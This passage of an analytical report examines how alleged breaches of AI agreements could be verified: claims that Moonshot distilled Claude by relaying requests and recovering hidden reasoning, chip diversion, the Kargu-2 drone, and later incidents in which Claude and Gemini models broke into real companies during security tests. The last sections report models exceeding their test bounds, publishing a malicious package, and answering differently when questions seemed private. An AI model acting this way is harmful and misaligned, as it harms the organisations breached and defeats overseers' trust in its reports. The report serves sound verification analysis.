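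Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless warned of sanctions. The Commerce Department was already investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were using American chips illegally, according to *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg. A Moonshot spokesperson did not respond to Reuters.

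Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that outside AI experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

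China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation in a statement that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry pointed to the short interval between the releases and said the Americans had no actual evidence and no legal basis. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard.

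The ministry was right that the US government had published no proof. But its complaint about a double standard doesn't show whether Moonshot distilled Fable, which it could have done whether or not American companies do the same to Chinese models. The complaint has some force only because no agreed rule bans distillation. If a treaty banned it, saying that everyone does it would amount to admitting a violation. Critics of Anthropic could make a similar complaint by pointing to the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, but it is not evidence about how Moonshot trained K3.

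### Whether there was time to distill Fable

Xian's timeline left out Fable's first release. Anthropic put the model on sale on 9 June, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July. Anyone using Claude through a reseller could therefore have used Fable for about three days in June, and again for two weeks before K3 came out.

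That is still far too little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but distillation doesn't require doing so. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, then improve it with a much smaller set of examples. They can use another model's outputs in this second stage, after most of the computing is done.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes to Moonshot over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected 750,000 exchanges in three days in June and another 3.5 million in two weeks in July. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but it does not say how many fewer.

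The timeline defence therefore rules out Moonshot having built K3 mainly from Fable, but Fable could still have helped at the end. A large late contribution is less likely, because Moonshot also needed time to train on the July material and test the result. The defence does not answer the charge that Moonshot distilled an older Claude model, which it could have used for months.

K3's own behaviour does not settle the question either. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the model "somewhat distilled" and estimated that it was about six months behind the best closed models. He thought Moonshot was closer to the leaders in the later stage of training than in the first. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could a shortage of chips, which would limit the first stage most.

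Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that British and American government testers found K3 performed significantly below other frontier models on cyber tasks. This result is consistent with distillation from Fable, because Anthropic had given Fable strong safeguards in that field, and a company copying its answers would have had trouble getting the cyber skills.

### Kimi requests in Anthropic's logs

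In its September report, Anthropic makes a more detailed accusation, alleging that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Moonshot then allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to extract Claude's reasoning, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic withholds the full reasoning because competitors can train on it, and sends the customer's software a coded reference instead. Anthropic says Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into the full text.

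The report makes similar allegations against other Chinese companies. The periods it covers differ, so the table adds a daily average.

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
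| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These totals are weak evidence by themselves, since a large lawful customer might also send millions of requests. The trick with the coded references is much stronger evidence, because an ordinary user has no reason to recover hidden reasoning thousands of times. A security researcher might test the trick, but would be very unlikely to use thousands of fake accounts.

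Attribution is the weaker part of Anthropic's case. The company says it attributed the campaigns to specific developers "with high confidence", but does not explain how it connected these accounts to Moonshot. Its report says that different organisations often share resellers, and that some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. For a dating-app scam in the same report, Anthropic published domains and network addresses that others could check, but it published none for Moonshot.

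Moonshot appears not to have answered the September allegations publicly. It could argue that a reseller had advertised Kimi and supplied Claude without Moonshot's knowledge. A dishonest reseller would normally do the opposite and pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, although stolen accounts might make Claude free to the reseller. Moonshot's silence is weak evidence of guilt, because lawyers often advise even innocent companies to say nothing.

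Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with Moonshot and would benefit if governments restricted Chinese models. But its report is somewhat more credible because it does not fully support the White House. Anthropic says Moonshot sent the vast majority of the relayed requests to Opus, an older and less powerful line of Claude models. It names Fable as a target only in Zhipu's case, and says Zhipu gave up because of the safeguards. It does not say that Moonshot used the material for K3, though it does name the Alibaba models it believes benefited.

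The report covers only selected cases, so it could have omitted a campaign against Fable, and the US government may have had other sources. Still, Anthropic held the logs of requests to Fable and had a strong reason to publicise an attack on its best product. If Moonshot had distilled Fable on a large scale, it would probably have appeared in the report. The evidence published by September therefore made it more likely that Moonshot had distilled Claude, but somewhat less likely that it had relied on Fable, which Kratsios had alleged.

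Neither company's records would be enough alone. Anthropic can see what went into and out of Claude, but only Moonshot knows what it trained K3 on. If customers had kept Kimi's answers to the relayed requests, an outside laboratory could check independently by searching Anthropic's logs for the same text. Moonshot could also defend itself by letting the laboratory re-run some of the disputed requests, as Karvonen and colleagues did in their tests, to see whether Kimi produced the answers customers had received.

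Such a check would expose secrets that have nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic says one of the relayed requests came from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who had uploaded surveillance data on one person, including video from cameras outside military sites in Chengdu. Another contained working passwords from major Chinese companies. China would probably not want a foreign inspector to read such files, even if they cleared Moonshot. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that China would refuse the check whether or not Moonshot was guilty.

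US intelligence and law enforcement agencies supported the broader accusation. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory, which the NSA announced on its website. The agencies said that distillation was the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, according to CyberScoop, and named six companies, including Moonshot. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they also listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

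That is much more than Kratsios had offered in July. But Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities where appropriate, so the advisory may be based partly on the same logs. If so, it adds less to the case against Moonshot than an independent source would.

### Chips in Southeast Asia

The allegation about chips in Thailand should be easier to check than the one about Fable, because sellers and data centre owners have their own records of where chips went. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows how much investigators can learn from such records.

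American investigators opened the case in 2024 because they suspected Megaspeed of routing restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month. American and Singaporean officials also carried out an on-site inspection and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department added seven companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms on it. Six were affiliated with Megaspeed, and the seventh was a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba.

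The investigators had asked for the seller's records and had a cooperative host government, yet the official rule does not say that any chips were diverted. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites only a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. That standard is much easier to meet than reasonable grounds to believe that a diversion took place. A finding of risk is also harder to rebut, since a company cannot disprove a future risk by showing that all its chips are still in place.

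Even finding every chip in place might not show who was using them. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, one of the listed companies, had operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Under such an arrangement, Alibaba could use the chips over the internet, and the operator could truthfully say it had shipped nothing to China.

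Such use may also have been lawful. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. At least some of this access presumably needed no licence before then, or the government would not have needed a new rule. Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand might not have needed one, although Kratsios called it a violation. Buying servers with GB300 chips would have been harder to defend, because the United States already barred their sale to Chinese firms.

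Unnamed people familiar with the companies have since given some support to both accusations. They said Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing, The Business Times reported. That suggests Moonshot depends on overseas computing, but not that it obtained it illegally. One of them also said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, which would make sense only if Z.ai had been relying on distillation.

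### The accuser as judge

The committee that decided to list the Megaspeed companies consists of officials from the US Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury. The government that made the accusation therefore also judged it. This avoids the deadlock of a joint commission, but China has no reason to accept the result. Anthropic could try to sue Moonshot for breaking its terms of service, but it would struggle to enforce a judgment in China. Chinese authorities could demand Moonshot's training records, but their government has already called the accusation baseless.

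American officials don't always act on their own findings either. In June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By late November news outlets had reported no sanction or Entity List entry against Moonshot. The evidence may have been too weak, or Washington may not have wanted to endanger its talks with China on AI and trade.

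The November licensing rule will make the US government's case simpler to prove. Officials will need to show that a Chinese company used a large amount of American computing power abroad without a licence, but not which model it trained or whose outputs it trained on.

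## Evidence of how a deployed AI system was used

The accusations against Moonshot and Alibaba concern how companies trained their models and where they got computing power. An agreement could also restrict what states do with finished AI systems, for example by banning weapons that attack without a human decision. A breach might leave bodies and wreckage, as a gas attack does, which investigators could examine without the accused state's help. They would still have to find out what the AI had done and what people had told it to do.

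### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known case comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled the east. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo on the country, reported that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is an attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

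The panel described what the weapons could do more than any particular event. The passage gives no date, place or victim for an autonomous attack, and the "or" makes it unclear which weapons hit which targets. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, pointed out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. STM denied that its drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. KPBS (2021) reported that an operator could use the Kargu-2 either autonomously or manually.

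Investigators could test whether a working drone can choose its own targets, but they could not tell from wreckage whether a drone had done so in Libya. Although the motor, camera and markings can identify the make, they are the same whether the drone or a person chose the target.

Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could use neutron signatures to tell banned missiles from permitted ones that looked the same, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A Kargu-2 drone is physically the same whether a person is controlling it or it is choosing its own target, so inspectors would have no such difference to measure.

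A memory chip might survive the explosion, but its data might be encrypted. Radio recordings could also show whether a control signal was reaching the drone when it attacked. If none was, nobody approved the strike at that moment, although somebody might have picked the target before launch, as with an ordinary guided missile. In Libya, however, the panel credited the Turkish-backed side with signals intelligence and electronic jamming, so the side that would have been accused was also the best equipped to record the signals.

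The panel did reach a firm finding on a different rule, listing Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya as a violation of the arms embargo. It only had to identify the weapon and its supplier, because the embargo applied no matter how anyone operated the drone.

### What the rules under discussion would require

Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the conference left the question open, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

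Government experts had already agreed in September on a set of possible elements for such rules. The text defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, not by what it was designed to do, their chairman said, according to a United Nations transcript. This should make disputes like the one over STM's denial easier to settle, since an examiner would only have to show what the drone can do.

But the text does not ban every weapon that meets the definition. It requires human judgement and control, and investigators cannot tell whether these were exercised by examining the weapon. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed ways to exercise control, such as limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Investigators could check some of these limits from outside, since a crater shows where a weapon struck. But they would need to know what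 limits the commander had set, and the draft had no provision for states to disclose them. It left each state to investigate possible violations through its own internal mechanisms.

The draft that the experts discussed in August also required the operation of these weapons to be traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A traceability rule would probably have required armed forces to keep some record of what each weapon did. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the final text dropped both requirements, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that had weakened it.

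Governments also disagree about what human control means. Turkey put on record that it did not read the text as requiring constant, direct human control or the sharing of source code. The following week Russia said that each state should decide the forms and methods of control, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If every state can choose its own form of control, an accused state can claim that its weapon complied even if everyone agrees on how it worked.

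Trump and Xi reportedly reached an even vaguer understanding in Shenzhen, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote only of "major" decisions and noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

"Involved" could mean that an officer approves each target, approves a list of targets, or only orders the launch. Using a Kargu-2 that found its own target would comply under the loosest reading, because a person ordered the launch.

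### Proving that a person decided

Suppose a treaty required a person to approve each target. To show that someone had done so, a state would need a record of what the weapon's sensors detected, which target the software proposed, what the operator saw, who approved the attack and when. An approval half a second after the proposal would suggest that the operator had clicked without looking. The record would also need the command as the weapon received it, to show that the weapon had waited for approval.

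The accused state's armed forces would hold the record of how the system was used. They could alter it after an accusation, and even an innocent military might refuse to release it, because it would reveal how well its sensors work and how its commanders choose targets.

A sealed log would address the first problem and reduce the second. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed one in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). The armed forces would keep the full record of each attack and give an international body a hash of it. Data centre operators would do the same under Cankaya and colleagues' proposal. After an accusation, the state would release only the record of the disputed attack, and the body would check it against the hash.

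A hash shows that nobody has changed the record since it was sealed, but not that the record was true to begin with. For example, software could log an approval that nobody gave. Data centre inspectors can catch a false record by re-running the computation. Investigators cannot re-run an officer's decision, so they would have to compare the log with other evidence, such as the time and place of the strike, intercepted signals and the operator's own account.

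As with data centre records, the treaty could make a missing log a breach in itself. Wreckage would then be much more useful, because investigators would only have to show that the accused state's weapon had carried out the strike, and the state would have to produce the matching log. But jamming often cuts data links in war, and a weapon without a link cannot send its log. Armed forces also have the most reason to use autonomous weapons where jamming is heavy, so logs would most often be missing for innocent reasons in the places where breaches were most likely.

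### Break-ins during security tests

Cyberattacks raise the same questions about what outsiders can see, and some unintended ones in 2026 left unusually complete records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each happened during an exercise in which the model was asked to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The model was told there was no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

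Investigators of a gas attack start with the victims and look for the attacker, whereas Anthropic looked for victims by searching its own logs. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

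Each break-in was easy to trace to a particular model because Anthropic knew which model had produced each log. The table compares the evidence the attacks left on other people's systems with the additional evidence in the logs.

| Model | Traces outside Anthropic | What the logs added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Access to a company's database and login details | The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
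| Claude Mythos 5 | A malicious software package, installed on 15 systems, and access to a security company's database | The model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | A scan of about 9,000 targets and a break-in at one company | The model stopped after concluding that its target was real |

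A victim that kept good records could have found the traces in the middle column, but they would not have shown that an AI was responsible, because the models used basic methods that human hackers also use, such as exploiting weak passwords. Mythos 5 uploaded its package to a public registry, which automatically removed it about an hour later, and the uploader's account was registered with a disposable email address. An internet address might have led investigators to the test environment, but only the logs contained the instructions the model had received.

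Even the owner of the logs can miss a break-in. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of test runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, dating from January. A wider search of about 481 million logs found no others of similar severity. A state that answered an accusation by honestly reporting that it had searched its logs and found nothing might therefore still be wrong.

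Google's case shows how long such events can stay out of public view. Its Gemini models broke into three companies in May, during a test run by Irregular, the firm that had also built Anthropic's exercises. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Google confirmed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had revealed it. *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that Gemini repeatedly guessed passwords in one case. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information, but outsiders would need the victims' records or the test logs to confirm that. CNN had reported a similar break-in by a Meta model in August.

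### The defence that the machine acted on its own

These cases make a new denial plausible. A state accused of a cyberattack can admit that its AI system broke into a rival's network but say that nobody intended it. Before 2026 that might have sounded like an excuse, but several leading developers have now had their AI systems break into networks without anyone intending it.

The instructions in the log are the best evidence for or against this defence, because they are in effect a written order. The IIT never found out who ordered the attack on Kafr Zeita, whereas anyone with the complete log of an AI attack could read what the operator asked for. But vague instructions would be open to dispute. The prompts in Anthropic's four cases told the model to find the hidden information but did not say which systems were off limits.

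The log is less reliable as evidence of why the model acted as it did. In July, Anthropic said the models had believed they were in a simulation and described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September, it revised this account and said it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs.

In the meantime, Anthropic had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the information the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time, and they had judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original log, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also restarted the model from just before it committed to uploading the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged far more often that the target might be real, but it went ahead just as often.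 It abandoned the original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

Questioning the model did not produce reliable evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as private, and 13% otherwise. Anthropic had complete logs and the model itself, but still could not be sure whether the model's stated belief was genuine. A treaty that prohibited only intentional attacks would therefore be very hard to enforce against a state that blamed its software. A rule that made states answerable for what their systems did would be easier to enforce. The December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons took this approach, stating that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines.

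Investigators of chemical attacks have to consider a similar defence, that a rogue unit acted without orders. This is harder to believe for sarin, because people have to make the ingredients, prepare the bomb and fly the aircraft, and any of them might later talk. An AI break-in can happen without accomplices. In each of Anthropic's cases, single copies of a model worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours, and the people running the tests did not know the connection was open.

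Investigators could, however, give the same model the same instructions many times and see how often it attacked outsiders, which they cannot do with a pilot. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If an accused state's model attacked outsiders in only 1% of such trials, an accident would still be possible but much harder to believe. The state would have to hand over the model it had used, which investigators could check against a hash recorded before the incident.

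A state could also arrange an accident by leaving a connection open and giving a reckless model vague instructions. The log might then look the same as the log of a real accident. The choice of victim would be a better clue to intent. Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched that of the fictional target, a coincidence one would expect in an accident. It would be much harder to explain as accidental if a model repeatedly got into a rival's defence ministry.

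A state's claim that an attack was an accident would also be more believable if the state notified the victims promptly than if it mentioned the accident only after its rival had traced the attack. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying the first three break-ins, before any of them had complained.
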